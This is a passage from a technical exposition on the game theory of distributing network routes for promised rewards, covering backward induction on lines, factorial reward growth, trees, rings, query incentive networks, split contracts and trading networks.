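Haxell and Wilfong proved that every fractional problem has a stable solution. Kintali describes their two-stage proof in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems* (2008). Scarf's lemma, a result in combinatorics, gives solutions that are stable up to an arbitrarily small error, and a limiting argument then gives an exactly stable one. *A Fractional BGP Game* (2008) shows that some problems, unlike the example above, need shares other than zero, one half and one.

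*Preference Games and Personalized Equilibria, with Applications to Fractional BGP* (Poplawski, Sundaram and colleagues, 2008) proves that these solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which networks choose their shares. The fractional game therefore always has an equilibrium, even where the ordinary game has none. Mixed equilibria provide a similar guarantee, but the shares are not probabilities. If X, Y and Z each tossed a coin to choose a route, then a quarter of the time X would try to go through Y when Y was not going directly. In the fractional solution, X's traffic through Y always matches traffic that Y sends directly.

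Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, show that finding a fractional equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. BGP would not find one anyway, because it picks a single best route for each block. The reward game does not need fractional routes while promises stay fixed, because falling rewards already guarantee a stable assignment of whole routes. The fractional result also does not determine what the networks should promise, because it takes their preferences between paths as given.

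## Solving the game where no two networks compete

Once a network knows that routes will settle, it can calculate what each promise would earn. The calculation is simplest when every network can learn of a route to D from only one neighbour, as on a line of networks leading away from D or on a tree. No other network can outbid that neighbour, so it promises more than 1 only when its customer needs the money to attract customers of its own.

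### Backward induction on a line

Suppose five networks form a line and are numbered outwards from D. Network 5 has nobody to sell to, so it accepts any reward of at least 1 and promises nothing. Network 4 can gain only network 5 as a customer, and a promise of 1 is enough to do so, so it promises 1 whenever it receives at least 2.

With a reward of r, network 3 earns r − 1 if it promises 1, because network 4 is then its only customer. If it promises 2, network 4 can sell to network 5, and network 3 earns its margin on both, for a total of 2(r − 2). The two promises earn the same when r is 3, and the larger one earns more for any higher reward. If we assume that an indifferent network always chooses the wider reach, working back through networks 2 and 1 gives a complete plan for every network.

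| Reward received | Network 1 promises | Network 2 promises | Network 3 promises | Network 4 promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 or more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Khoury and colleagues prove that this method always produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever D promises. Each entry is the best reply to the reward in its row, even if the network will never receive that reward. The proof extends to trees because each network on a tree still has only one possible supplier, and networks on separate branches do not affect one another.

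Over long stretches of the table, a larger reward doesn't make the route travel any further. If D raised its promise from 11 to 30, network 1 would still promise 5 and keep all the extra money.

### The minimum reward

The smallest reward D can promise that gets the route to all five networks is 11. Let f(K) be the smallest reward from D that makes it an equilibrium for the route to reach every network when the furthest is K hops away. Then f(1) is 1, which covers the network's cost, and f(2) is 2, because the first network must be able to promise the second a smaller whole number.

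For longer lines, consider a network that receives r and has at least k networks beyond it, where k is 2 or more. It can promise f(k), reach k of them and earn k(r − f(k)). Or it can promise f(k − 1), reach one fewer and earn (k − 1)(r − f(k − 1)). The difference between the two is

r − [k f(k) − (k − 1) f(k − 1)]

The network therefore goes for the extra customer only if its reward is at least as large as the expression in square brackets. The network itself is one hop on the way, so this expression is the minimum reward for k + 1 hops. Writing K for k + 1 gives

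f(K) = (K − 1) f(K − 1) − (K − 2) f(K − 2)

Subtracting f(K − 1) from both sides shows how fast the reward grows:

f(K) − f(K − 1) = (K − 2) [f(K − 1) − f(K − 2)]

The increase on reaching K hops is K − 2 times the one before. The increase from one hop to two is 1, so the increase on reaching K hops is (K − 2)!, the product of the whole numbers up to K − 2. The increases grow this way because an extra hop on a line brings a distributor only one more customer, while the higher promise applies to all the customers it already had.

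| Hops to the furthest network | Increase from the last hop | Minimum reward | D's total payment | Total cost of holding the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 55 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 35 | 210 | 6 |
| 7 | 120 | 155 | 1,085 | 7 |
| 8 | 720 | 875 | 7,000 | 8 |

Murthy's (2002) entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, *A067078*, lists the same numbers purely as arithmetic. Its tenth term is 46,235 and its twentieth is about 6.8 quadrillion.

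The reward grows factorially with the number of hops, which is faster than the exponential growth Khoury and colleagues describe. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor at every step, but here the factor keeps rising. The reward roughly triples between five hops and six, and grows eighteenfold between nineteen and twenty. Arcaute and colleagues found the same kind of growth for paid searches along a chain and called it superexponential.

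### Five hops in full

If D promises 11, the five networks earn the following.

| Network | Reward received | Promise made | Reward less cost | Earnings from distribution | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 34 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | nothing | 0 | none | 0 |

D pays 55 for a route that costs the five networks a total of 5 to hold. Network 1 gets 34 of the remaining 50, just over two thirds, although network 4 does everything that network 1 does. Network 1 has the advantage because D can reach the other networks only through it.

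D could pay much less if each network kept a margin of exactly 1. D could then promise 5, the promises along the line would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, and D would pay 25. But on receiving 4, network 2 would earn more by promising 2 than 3, because a margin of 2 on two networks earns 4 and a margin of 1 on three networks earns 3. The route would then stop at network 4.

The game fixes D's promise at the value D places on each network. If D could choose its promise, it would face the same calculation as a distributor. Suppose each network with a route is worth v to D. Reaching all five with a promise of 11 gives D 5(v − 11), and reaching only four with a promise of 5 gives it 4(v − 5), so including the fifth network is worthwhile only when v is at least 35. If v is 20, D makes 60 by promising 5 and leaving out network 5, compared with 45 from full reach. A promise of 11 is therefore enough for full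 reach, but a profit-maximising D would often promise less.

The equilibrium also depends on networks ignoring empty threats. Suppose network 2 announces that it will sell the route only if it receives at least 8. Network 1 would do best to give in, because a margin of 3 on four networks earns 12, while selling to network 2 alone earns at most 10. Network 2's profit would rise from 10 to 22, and network 1's would fall from 34 to 22. These plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if network 1 promised 5 anyway, network 2 would give up 6 in earnings by carrying out its threat, so network 1 has no reason to believe it.

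Backward induction rules out empty threats by a network against its supplier in this game. Khoury and colleagues argue that the reward a network receives rules them out by constraining what the network can do. But the reward limits how much the network can promise, and does not prevent it from threatening to promise too little.

### Why ties matter

A promise of 11 is just enough for the route to reach network 5. Network 1 earns 24 by promising 5, but it would earn the same by promising 3, which would give it a margin of 8 on three networks and leave network 5 without a route. Networks 2 and 3 would also earn the same from distribution, 6 and 2 respectively, if they stopped one hop short. Only network 4 strictly prefers to sell as far as it can, because otherwise it would earn nothing from distribution. On a line of any length, the minimum reward leaves every distributor except the last indifferent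 between selling as far as it can and stopping one hop short.

A network's choice of what to promise can greatly affect the other networks' profits. If network 1 promised 3, its own profit would still be 34, but the combined profit of the networks beyond it would fall from 16 to 6.

D cannot solve this by adding 1 to its promise. A reward of 12 would make network 1 strictly prefer to promise 5, but network 2 would still receive only 5 and could stop short. To prevent that, network 1 would have to promise more, which would make full reach less attractive to network 1 and require an even higher reward from D. If every indifferent network stops one hop short, the minimum rewards for one to eight hops become 1, 2, 4, 9, 25, 90, 416 and 2,373. On long lines, these minimums are about 2.7 times the original ones.

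Khoury and colleagues define f(K) as the smallest reward for which an equilibrium with full reach exists. This definition therefore assumes that ties are resolved in favor of the destination, D. D would have to promise a reward of 25 to be sure of reaching a network five hops away.

### What branching changes

The answer is very different for a complete binary tree in which D has one neighbour and every network has two customers until the tree ends after K hops. D can then reach every network by promising a reward of K. No smaller promise would work, because the reward has to fall by at least 1 at each hop.

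With five hops, the tree has 31 networks. Network 1 receives 5 and chooses between these promises to its two customers:

| Promise to each customer | Margin | Networks reached | Earnings from distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Network 1 keeps only 1 and passes on the rest, and every distributor further out does the same. None of them is indifferent, so it no longer matters how ties are broken. D pays 155 for 31 networks, or 5 each. On a line of 31 networks, by contrast, D would have to promise each one a 31-digit sum.

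The difference comes from how many customers an extra hop brings. Suppose a distributor can reach one hop further by raising its promise by Δ, and that doing so multiplies the number of networks it reaches by g. If its margin after the change is m, the change pays when m × g is at least m + Δ, or

m ≥ Δ / (g − 1)

On the five-hop line, network 1 raises its promise from 3 to 5 to go from three networks to four. Δ is 2 and g is 4/3, so the margin must be at least 6 and D must promise 11. On the binary tree, an extra hop turns N networks on a branch into 2N + 1. That makes g larger than 2, so a margin of 1 is always enough when Δ is 1. If g were 1.5, the necessary margin would double at every hop.

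Khoury and colleagues note that the minimum reward grows only in proportion to depth on complete trees with two or more branches at each network. They warn that fast-growing rewards could make the payment scheme infeasible on sparse networks with long paths. They add that the internet's paths are short, but leave open how well the scheme would suit it. The position of the branches also matters, so short paths and plenty of branches are not enough.

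Suppose four networks form a line and the last one has 100 end points as customers. Those end points are five hops from D, but D can reach them by promising 5 instead of 11, because every distributor on the line can gain at least 100 customers by passing on all but 1 of its reward.

Now take a shorter path, with only two networks in the line before the 100 end points. D can reach all 102 networks by promising 3. But suppose one of the end points acquires a customer of its own, four hops from D. Network 1 would have to raise its promise to network 2 from 2 to 3, and it would lose 1 on each of the 101 networks it already reaches in order to gain one more. It will do this only if it receives at least 104:

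(104 − 3) × 102 = (104 − 2) × 101

Reaching the last network would raise D's bill from 306 to 10,712. On a line without branches, a reward of only 5 is enough for four hops. The extra branches make the last network harder to reach because the contract sets a single rate for all networks beyond a given neighbour, so network 1 cannot offer network 2 more for the last network alone.

### Query incentive networks

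Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar effect of branching in 2005, in a model of people who pay for answers. A searcher has a question that one participant in n can answer. The promised reward, a whole number, shrinks each time a participant passes the question on, as in Li and colleagues' peer-to-peer searches. If several answers come back, the searcher picks one and pays only along the path that led to it. Each participant on that path spends 1 to pass the answer back, so a participant who is promised r and promises s to the next earns r − s − 1 if the searcher picks their path, and nothing otherwise.

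The participants form an infinite tree with gaps. Each has d possible children, and each child is present with probability q, so the average number of children is b = qd. Participants must decide what to promise before they know who is present. Under mild technical conditions, there is exactly one pure equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same rule.

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked how large a reward the searcher must promise to get an answer with some fixed probability as answers become rarer. If b is below 1, the tree is certain to die out, and no reward will help once answers are rare enough. If b is above 2, a reward proportional to the logarithm of n is enough, which is about the number of levels the search has to cover. If b is between 1 and 2, the tree can go on forever, and when it does, an answer is very likely to lie within a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of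 n. Surprisingly, the reward must still grow as a power of n, which is exponential in the number of levels.

The rule for margins on a tree explains the threshold. In a search, g is the factor by which one more level multiplies the chance of finding an answer. While an answer is still unlikely, g is close to b after the first few levels. If b is 1.5, each increase in the promise has to be about twice the one before, so the reward grows exponentially with depth. If b is 3, each increase could be half the one before, so the increases stay near the smallest amount that whole numbers and the cost of replying allow. The threshold is b = 2, where b − 1 equals 1 and each increase has to be about the same as the one before.

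Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed that each possible neighbour is present independently of the others. Arcaute and colleagues instead allowed the number of children to follow any probability distribution with a fixed maximum, and proved that the threshold remains at an average of 2 children. Chen and colleagues report that Kota and Narahari found a similar threshold when the number of neighbours follows a power law, which means that a few participants have very many neighbours.

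Arcaute and colleagues proved that on a chain, where everyone has exactly one child, the reward must exceed (j − 3)! for a search to reach j levels. If one participant in a hundred has the answer, the searcher must reach 69 of them to have an even chance of finding it. Reaching 69 levels would therefore require a reward with at least 93 digits.

The threshold disappears if the searcher wants to be nearly certain of an answer. Arcaute and colleagues considered a success probability of 1 − 1/n, so the permitted chance of failure shrinks as answers become rarer. The reward then has to grow as a power of n, however many children participants have. The search needs only a few more levels, but each adds very little to the chance of success. On a full binary tree, for example, another level raises a 99% chance of success to about 99.99%, so g is only about 1.01, and the next increase in the promise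 has to be roughly 100 times the last.

### Which parallels hold

Participants in both games choose between a larger margin and a wider reach, and the same rule determines when the wider reach is more profitable. Both games therefore have factorial growth on a line and slow growth on a full tree. Khoury and colleagues compare their result for the line with the exponential growth that Kleinberg and Raghavan found when b is between 1 and 2, but the chain, where b is exactly 1, is a closer match.

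The average number of children is not a useful measure for routes. In any finite tree, every network except the top one is the child of exactly one other network, so the average is always below 1. Even the complete binary tree of 31 networks averages 30/31. Kleinberg and Raghavan's average describes what a participant in an infinite tree expects to find beyond it, and all participants expect the same. In the route distribution game, each network knows exactly what lies beyond each neighbour and sets its promises accordingly, so covering one branch can cost far more than covering another.

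The two payers' different aims also affect the cost. A searcher's chance of success cannot exceed 1, so extra levels must eventually add little to it. But on a complete binary tree, each extra hop keeps doubling the number of networks that D reaches. D can therefore demand to reach the whole tree without the high cost that Arcaute and colleagues found when the searcher demands near certainty.

On the uneven tree in the earlier example, the single customer four hops from D is like the last 1% of success in a search. Adding it raises the number of networks reached only from 101 to 102, so g is barely above 1 and the required margin is very large. A destination that could accept reaching nearly every network would not need such a large margin, but an address block that some networks cannot reach is of limited use to its owner.

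### Split contracts

In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the winning team, from MIT, recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours and found the balloons in under nine hours. Whoever found a balloon received $2,000. The person who had recruited the finder received $1,000, that person's recruiter received $500, and the reward kept halving up the chain. The total paid for a balloon could not exceed $4,000, however long the chain.

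The halving rule removes the trade-off that makes fixed promises expensive. Under a fixed promise, a participant who wants the search to go further has to offer more, and then keeps less even if a close neighbour finds the answer. With the halving rule, a longer search adds the chance of a further payment without reducing the payment for a nearby find. If each person's chance of finding a balloon does not depend on how many others are looking, everyone's best strategy is to recruit all the people they know. Pickard and colleagues show that this remains an equilibrium when recruits reduce one another's chances, as long as no individual controls access to half the population.

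Cebrián, Coviello and colleagues (2012), in *Finding red balloons with split contracts*, analysed a general version in which each referrer receives some fraction of what the next person gets. According to Chen and colleagues, the cost of finding an answer with a fixed probability then grows only as the logarithm of n for any average above 1, so the jump at 2 disappears. The cost of near certainty still grows as a power of n. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) turned the idea into a general requirement that everyone on the winning path receive at least a set fraction of the next person's reward.

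A halving rule applied to routes would cost D much less. Each time a network took the route, D would pay 1 to that network, 1/2 to its supplier, 1/4 to the supplier's supplier and so on, which always adds up to less than 2. D would pay 8.06 in total instead of 55 on the five-hop line, and 14.01 instead of 7,000 on the eight-hop line. Every network would cover its cost of 1, and every distributor would earn extra from each customer.

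The scheme leaves networks less profit to cover other costs. Network 4 would earn only 1/2 from selling to network 5, so it would not sell if it also had to pay the separate distribution cost of 1 in Khoury and Abdallah's version of the game. Doubling all the payments would just cover that cost and still leave D paying about 16 on the five-hop line. The scheme also requires fractional payments, although a smaller unit of money would fix that.

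A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to impose the rule on networks that now set their own promises. Network 1 would earn 34 under the existing contract and less than 1 under the halving rule, so it would reject the change if it could. D would also need to know each network's distance in hops, whereas the existing contract needs only a count. And networks could gain by inventing extra hops, since a fake identity between two real networks would collect its own share.

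For searches, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that pays most of the money to whoever has the answer and the person who directly referred them, and a minimum payment to everyone else on the path. For any average above 1, the expected cost of searching h levels grows only as the square of h, even when the searcher wants to approach the best success rate the network allows. This scheme also relies on the searcher to set every payment in advance.

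Under either scheme, price would play no part in the choice of route. Under the halving rule, a network with offers from two neighbours would receive the same 1 from both and the same shares from its own customers. It would have no financial reason to prefer either neighbour, and there would be no falling reward to protect it from the endless switching that X, Y and Z went through. The fixed promises are expensive on a line, but they give rival suppliers a way to compete.

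## Solving the game where two networks compete

On a line or a tree, every network has only one possible supplier, and the networks nearest D keep most of the money. Khoury and colleagues study rings made up of D and an odd number of other networks, so one network sits directly opposite D and can choose between two suppliers. D promises both its neighbours the same reward, and the networks follow the fixed order of play. Earnings here mean earnings from distribution.

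### Two suppliers for one customer

In the smallest ring, D links to networks 1 and 2, which both link to network 3. Suppose D promises 10, networks 1 and 2 each promise 5 to network 3, and network 3 breaks ties in favour of network 1. Network 1 then earns a margin of 5 and network 2 earns nothing. Network 2 could earn 4 by promising 6, but network 1 would match it, and so on until both promise 9. They cannot go any higher, because a network must promise less than it was promised.

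This is the only pure equilibrium. If network 1 promised less than 9, it would lose its customer, while network 2 has no customer and cannot win one. As with the two shops, this is Bertrand competition, except that the networks raise their promises instead of cutting prices. The margin falls to 1, the smallest the rules allow, and the tie-breaking rule only determines which supplier gets it.

After costs, network 1 makes a total profit of 10, network 2 makes 9 and network 3 makes 8. If network 3 could buy only from network 1, D would still pay 10 per network, but network 3 would receive a promise of 1 and make nothing, and network 1 would make 18.

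### Five networks in a ring

The next ring has five networks. Network 1 sells to network 3, network 2 sells to network 4, and networks 3 and 4 compete to sell to network 5, which breaks ties in favour of network 3. Networks 1 and 2 therefore each have one customer that cannot buy elsewhere, and they compete indirectly for network 5.

Backward induction starts with networks 3 and 4. If both receive 3, both promise 2 to network 5, and network 3 wins the tie. If network 4 receives more than network 3, it can promise network 5 as much as network 3 receives, which network 3 cannot match. So network 5 joins the side whose first network promised more, or network 3's side if the promises are equal. But if networks 1 and 2 both promise only 1, networks 3 and 4 have nothing to pass on, and network 5 has no route.

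Khoury and colleagues describe this step slightly differently, with a rule that networks 3 and 4 both promise one less than the smaller of the two rewards they receive. If network 3 received 2 and network 4 received 3, both would promise 1, and network 5 would break the tie by choosing network 3. But in their payoff table, network 5 joins network 4 in this case, so network 4 must promise 2. The table is correct, because network 4 keeps 1 if it outbids network 3 by one and nothing if it loses the tie.

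Now suppose D promises 6. A promise by network 1 or network 2 earns it the following.

| Promise | Earnings without network 5 | Earnings with network 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

A promise of 1 always earns 5, while a promise of 4 or 5 earns at most 4, so neither network will promise 4 or 5. Network 1 can then always win network 5 by promising 3, because it wins ties. That earns it 6, so it will not promise 1 either. This leaves network 1 with promises of 2 and 3. Network 2 would lose to both by promising 2 and earn 4, less than the 5 it earns by promising 1, so it will promise 1 or 3.

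Four combinations remain. The table gives network 1's earnings and then network 2's.

| | Network 2 promises 1 | Network 2 promises 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 promises 2 | 8, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Network 1 promises 3 | 6, 5 | 6, 3 |

From the top left, network 2 can raise its earnings from 5 to 6 by promising 3, which wins it network 5. Network 1 then does better to match the 3, which raises its own earnings from 4 to 6. Network 2 has now lost network 5 and is paying network 4 more than it needs to, so it goes back to promising 1 and earns 5 instead of 3. With no serious rival, network 1 cuts its promise to 2, which returns the game to the top left. In every combination, one of the two networks can earn more by changing its promise, so there is no pure equilibrium.

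The cycle happens because a network cannot bid for network 5 without also paying its existing customer more. Network 2 accepts this when it expects to win, but when it expects to lose, it prefers to give up on network 5 and make as much as it can from network 4.

*Trading in Complex Networks* (2019) reports partly similar behavior in an experiment where people acted as intermediaries and charged for letting a good pass through them. Traders on the cheapest path, which got the business, raised their prices, and traders off that path lowered theirs. Similarly, network 1 takes more for itself once it is sure of network 5, and network 2 makes a better offer when it has lost network 5 and can win it back. But network 2 sometimes retreats, which would make little sense for a trader with no other income.

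Under the fixed order of play, the cycle occurs only in the networks' reasoning about one another. If they could revise their promises, network 5 would switch to network 4 and back each time the cycle repeated.

### Other promises from D

The same thing happens whenever D's promise, r, is above 5. Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which network 5 joins network 3's side. Network 2 then has only network 4 as a customer, so it promises 1, and network 1 needs to promise only 2 to keep network 5. But network 2 could now promise 3, win network 5 and earn 2(r − 3) instead of r − 1. Because r is above 5, network 2 would earn more by doing so, and this cannot be an equilibrium.

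If network 5 joins network 4's side instead, then by the same reasoning network 1 promises 1 and network 2 promises 2. Network 1 could match the 2, win the tie and earn 2(r − 2) instead of r − 1, which is more whenever r is above 3. The only other possibility is that network 5 has no route because neither network promises more than 1. Network 1 would then gain in the same way by promising 2.

If D promises 3, 4 or 5, there is a pure equilibrium in which network 1 promises 2, network 2 promises 1, and every network has a route. Network 2 does not compete for network 5 because winning it would not increase network 2's earnings. If D promises 5, for example, network 2 earns 4 whether it promises 1 and wins only network 4 or promises 3 and wins both customers.

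D's safest choice is to promise 4. If D promises 3, network 1 earns 2 whether or not it reaches network 5, so there is another equilibrium in which both networks promise 1 and network 5 has no route. Promising 4 removes that equilibrium because network 1 then strictly prefers to reach network 5.

### Choosing at random

Khoury and colleagues consider only pure equilibria. The ring with a promise of 6 still has a mixed equilibrium, as Nash's theorem guarantees for any game with finitely many players and choices. In that equilibrium, each network must make the other indifferent between the other's two promises, since otherwise the other would always choose the better one.

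Let p be the probability that network 1 promises 2. Network 2 earns 5 by promising 1. By promising 3, it earns 6 with probability p and 3 otherwise. The two promises earn the same when

5 = 6p + 3(1 − p)

which gives p = 2/3. Let q be the probability that network 2 promises 1. Network 1 earns 6 by promising 3. By promising 2, it earns 8 with probability q and 4 otherwise, so

6 = 8q + 4(1 − q)

and q = 1/2. Network 1 therefore promises 2 two thirds of the time and 3 otherwise, while network 2 promises 1 or 3 with equal probability. Their expected earnings are 6 and 5. None of the promises ruled out earlier would earn either of them more, and this is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, once networks 3 and 4 respond sensibly.

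Every network has a route in all four combinations, so D reaches them all even though the game has no pure equilibrium. D also pays 30 in every case, but it cannot predict the path. Network 5 joins network 3's side with probability 2/3 and network 4's side with probability 1/3, and it receives 1 or 2 with equal probability.

A mixed equilibrium is a weaker prediction than a pure one. Network 1 has no direct incentive to promise 2 exactly two thirds of the time, since both its promises earn 6 on average. It does so only because any other probability would let network 2 settle on one promise, and network 1 would then want to change its own promise.

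The ring has a pure Nash equilibrium but no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, so Khoury and Abdallah go too far in stating that it has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose network 4 plans never to sell to network 5, whatever it receives. Network 2 then gains nothing by promising more than 1, and network 1 can safely promise 2. Network 4 receives only 1, so it never has to carry out its plan. No network can gain by changing its own plan alone, so these plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if network 2 did promise 3, network 4 would lose money by refusing to sell, so backward induction rules out network 4's plan.

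### The minimum reward on a ring

Khoury and colleagues also prove that a ring of any size has a pure equilibrium in which every network has a route if D promises exactly f(K). Here K is the number of hops from D to the furthest network, and f(K) is the minimum reward for a line of that length. One side of the ring behaves like a line of K networks that ends with the network opposite D, while the other behaves like a line of K − 1 networks that ends just before it.

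In an example ring of seven networks, networks 1, 3 and 5 are on one side, networks 2, 4 and 6 are on the other, and network 7 is opposite D, four hops away. The minimum reward for four hops is 5. When D promises 5, the networks do the following.

| Network | Reward received | Promise made | Networks downstream | Earnings from distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
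| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 would earn the same 6 by promising 2 and leaving out network 7, and less with any other promise. Network 2 cannot win network 7 by promising 3, because that would match network 1's promise and network 7 breaks ties in favour of network 1's side. A promise of 4 would earn network 2 at most 1 × 3 = 3, half of what it earns already. Networks 3, 4 and 5 cannot gain either, so this is an equilibrium.

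The general proof uses the same comparison. With a promise of f(K) from D, networks 1 and 2 both earn (K − 1)!. Network 1 earns this from a margin of (K − 2)! on each of K − 1 networks. To win the last network, network 2 would have to promise more than network 1, and would then earn a smaller margin on the same number of networks. The two sides therefore divide the ring between them and do not compete for the last network.

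No smaller reward would work, for the same reason as on a line, so competition doesn't reduce the minimum reward for a given number of hops.

But closing a line into a ring reduces the number of hops. On a line of nine networks, D must promise 5,915 to reach them all. If the ninth network also links to D, the furthest network is five hops away and D must promise only 11. Its total payment falls from 53,235 to 99.

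### When a larger promise does harm

On the five-network ring, a promise of 3, 4 or 5 gives a pure equilibrium with full reach, but a promise of 6 does not. A larger promise can be worse because it leaves networks 1 and 2 with more to compete for. The last network is worth competing for when D promises 6, but not when it promises 5.

The range is wider on the seven-network ring. Suppose networks 1 and 2 keep promising 3 and 2 as D raises its promise, r, above 5. Network 2's best chance of winning network 7 is to promise 6. Network 4 would then have enough money to outbid network 3. Network 2 would earn 3(r − 6) instead of 2(r − 2), which is more only if r is above 14. So an equilibrium with full reach exists for every r from 5 to 14.

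This is consistent with the claim by Khoury and colleagues that rings with more than two stages have no equilibrium, because their claim concerns subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must hold even after promises that no network would actually make. For example, if D promises 10, networks 1 and 2 could both promise 6. Networks 3 and 4 would then compete over network 7 with 6 each, as networks 1 and 2 do on the smaller ring, and that contest has no pure equilibrium.

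Neither network has a reason to promise 6, and neither could cause this contest by changing its choice alone. The networks could plan to choose at random if the contest arose and still make definite choices in practice. The strict definition therefore makes larger rings look less stable than they are.

The oddity also depends on assuming that D promises exactly what each network is worth to it. Suppose each network on the five-network ring is worth 6 to D. D makes nothing if it promises 6. If it promises 3, it can reach all five networks and make 5 × (6 − 3) = 15. If it promises 2, it reaches only four but makes 4 × (6 − 2) = 16. If each network were worth 10, D would make 35 by promising 3 and 32 by promising 2. D would never choose to promise 6, so a destination that sets its own price avoids the problem. Khoury and colleagues similarly suggest that f(K) is the promise a strategic destination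 would choose if it wanted to reach every network.

### Separate prices for separate customers

A pure equilibrium can exist even when intermediaries compete. *Trading networks with price-setting agents* (Blume, Easley and colleagues, 2009) studies a market in which buyers and sellers can deal only through traders. Each seller has one copy of a good and each buyer wants one. Each trader first offers a price to every seller and buyer it is linked to. The buyers and sellers then choose among their offers, and a trader that has promised more goods than it has bought pays a large penalty.

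As in the route game, the traders move first and their customers respond. But Blume and colleagues prove that the trading game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, and that every equilibrium is efficient, meaning that the goods go where they create the most value.

Khoury and Abdallah describe an example that closely resembles the five-network ring. Each of two traders has one buyer and one seller who can deal only with that trader, and a third buyer and seller can deal with either. Each buyer values the good at 1. In equilibrium, each trader makes a profit of 1 from its own pair, while competition drives the profit on the shared pair to zero. Like networks 1 and 2, each trader has some captive business and some that it must compete for, but the traders' choices do not cycle.

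Unlike network 2 in the route game, a trader can set a separate price for each customer. It can charge its own buyer the full value of 1 and offer the shared buyer a much better deal. Network 2 makes a single promise to network 4, which applies to both network 4 and network 5 beyond it. This feature of the contract also made the last network on an uneven tree so expensive to reach.

The ring has an equilibrium again if networks 1 and 2 can each promise one amount for their existing customer and another for network 5. Suppose D promises 6 and the order of play stays the same, so networks 3 and 4 still have only one supplier each. Networks 1 and 2 both promise 1 for the existing customer and 5 for network 5. Networks 3 and 4 both pass on a promise of 4, and network 5 chooses network 3. Network 1 earns 5 on network 3 and 1 on network 5, or 6 in total, and network 2 earns 5. Neither can gain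 by changing its promises. The same pattern works whenever D promises at least 3.

These earnings happen to equal the expected earnings in the mixed equilibrium. The main difference is that network 5 now receives 4 instead of 1 or 2. Networks 3 and 4 receive less, because nothing forces their suppliers to pay them more than 1 for their own routes.

The opposite change makes the trading game unstable. Suppose two traders get goods for free. Each has one buyer of its own, and they compete for a third, but each trader must charge both its buyers the same price. If both traders charge the same price above 1/2, either one gains by charging slightly less and winning the shared buyer. Near 1/2, two sales bring in about as much as one sale at a price of 1, so a trader does better to give up the shared buyer and charge 1. The other trader can then raise its price to just below 1, and the undercutting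 starts again.

The chain of resellers is another difference between the two games, but it does not cause the loss of equilibrium, since separate promises restore the equilibrium with the chain still in place. In *Trading in Networks*, Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2014) find that equilibrium exists when intermediaries along a chain post prices for passing on a single good, though the outcome may be inefficient. For example, if two intermediaries on the only path each demand the good's full value, no trade takes place, and neither can profit by changing its price alone.

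Restricting rewards to whole numbers is not the cause either. If rewards could be fractional, network 2 could outbid network 1 by a tiny amount, which would make winning network 5 even more tempting.

Khoury and Abdallah call the lack of equilibrium on the ring an artifact of the payoff formula, and this comparison supports their view. But separate promises would require the contract to identify networks instead of just counting them, and network 2 would need to know which customers network 4 could lose to a rival.

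Blume and colleagues also found that, roughly, a trader makes a profit only if it has an "essential" connection, one the market cannot replace without losing value. That matches the ring with separate promises. Network 1 is essential to network 3 and earns 5 there, but it is not essential to network 5 and earns only the minimum margin of 1.

Under some definitions of a stable outcome, an essential participant can earn nothing. Finster, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) study core outcomes in networks of two-party contracts. An outcome is in the core if no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves. Inessential participants always get nothing in the core, and in some markets essential ones get nothing either. A network that expected this result would have little reason to distribute routes.

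### Competition that repeats

The ring game is played once, but real networks compete for the same customers repeatedly, so a network that outbids a rival may face tougher competition from it later. *Applying the Repeated Game Framework to Multiparty Networked Applications* (Afergan, 2005) models this for networks that sell a customer connectivity to the same destination. These networks compete by lowering the price they charge the customer, whereas networks 1 and 2 compete by raising the reward they promise, but in both cases a network must accept a smaller margin to win more business.

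In each round, N networks with equal costs each announce a price at the same time. The cheapest gets all the traffic, and networks that tie for the lowest price split it equally. Another round follows with probability δ. Afergan first considers a simple strategy called price matching, in which each network starts at some agreed price and afterwards charges the lowest price from the previous round, as long as that covers its cost.

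Let m be the margin at the starting price and b the smallest possible price cut. A network that cuts its price gets all the traffic for one round at a margin of m − b. After that, the others match it and everyone shares the traffic at the lower margin. It has no reason to cut as long as

m/N ≥ (1 − δ)(m − b) + δ(m − b)/N

The left side is what a network earns per round if nobody cuts. The right side is its average after a cut, weighted by how likely the game is to continue. The largest margin that satisfies this is

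m = b(N − δN + δ) / ((1 − δ)(N − 1))

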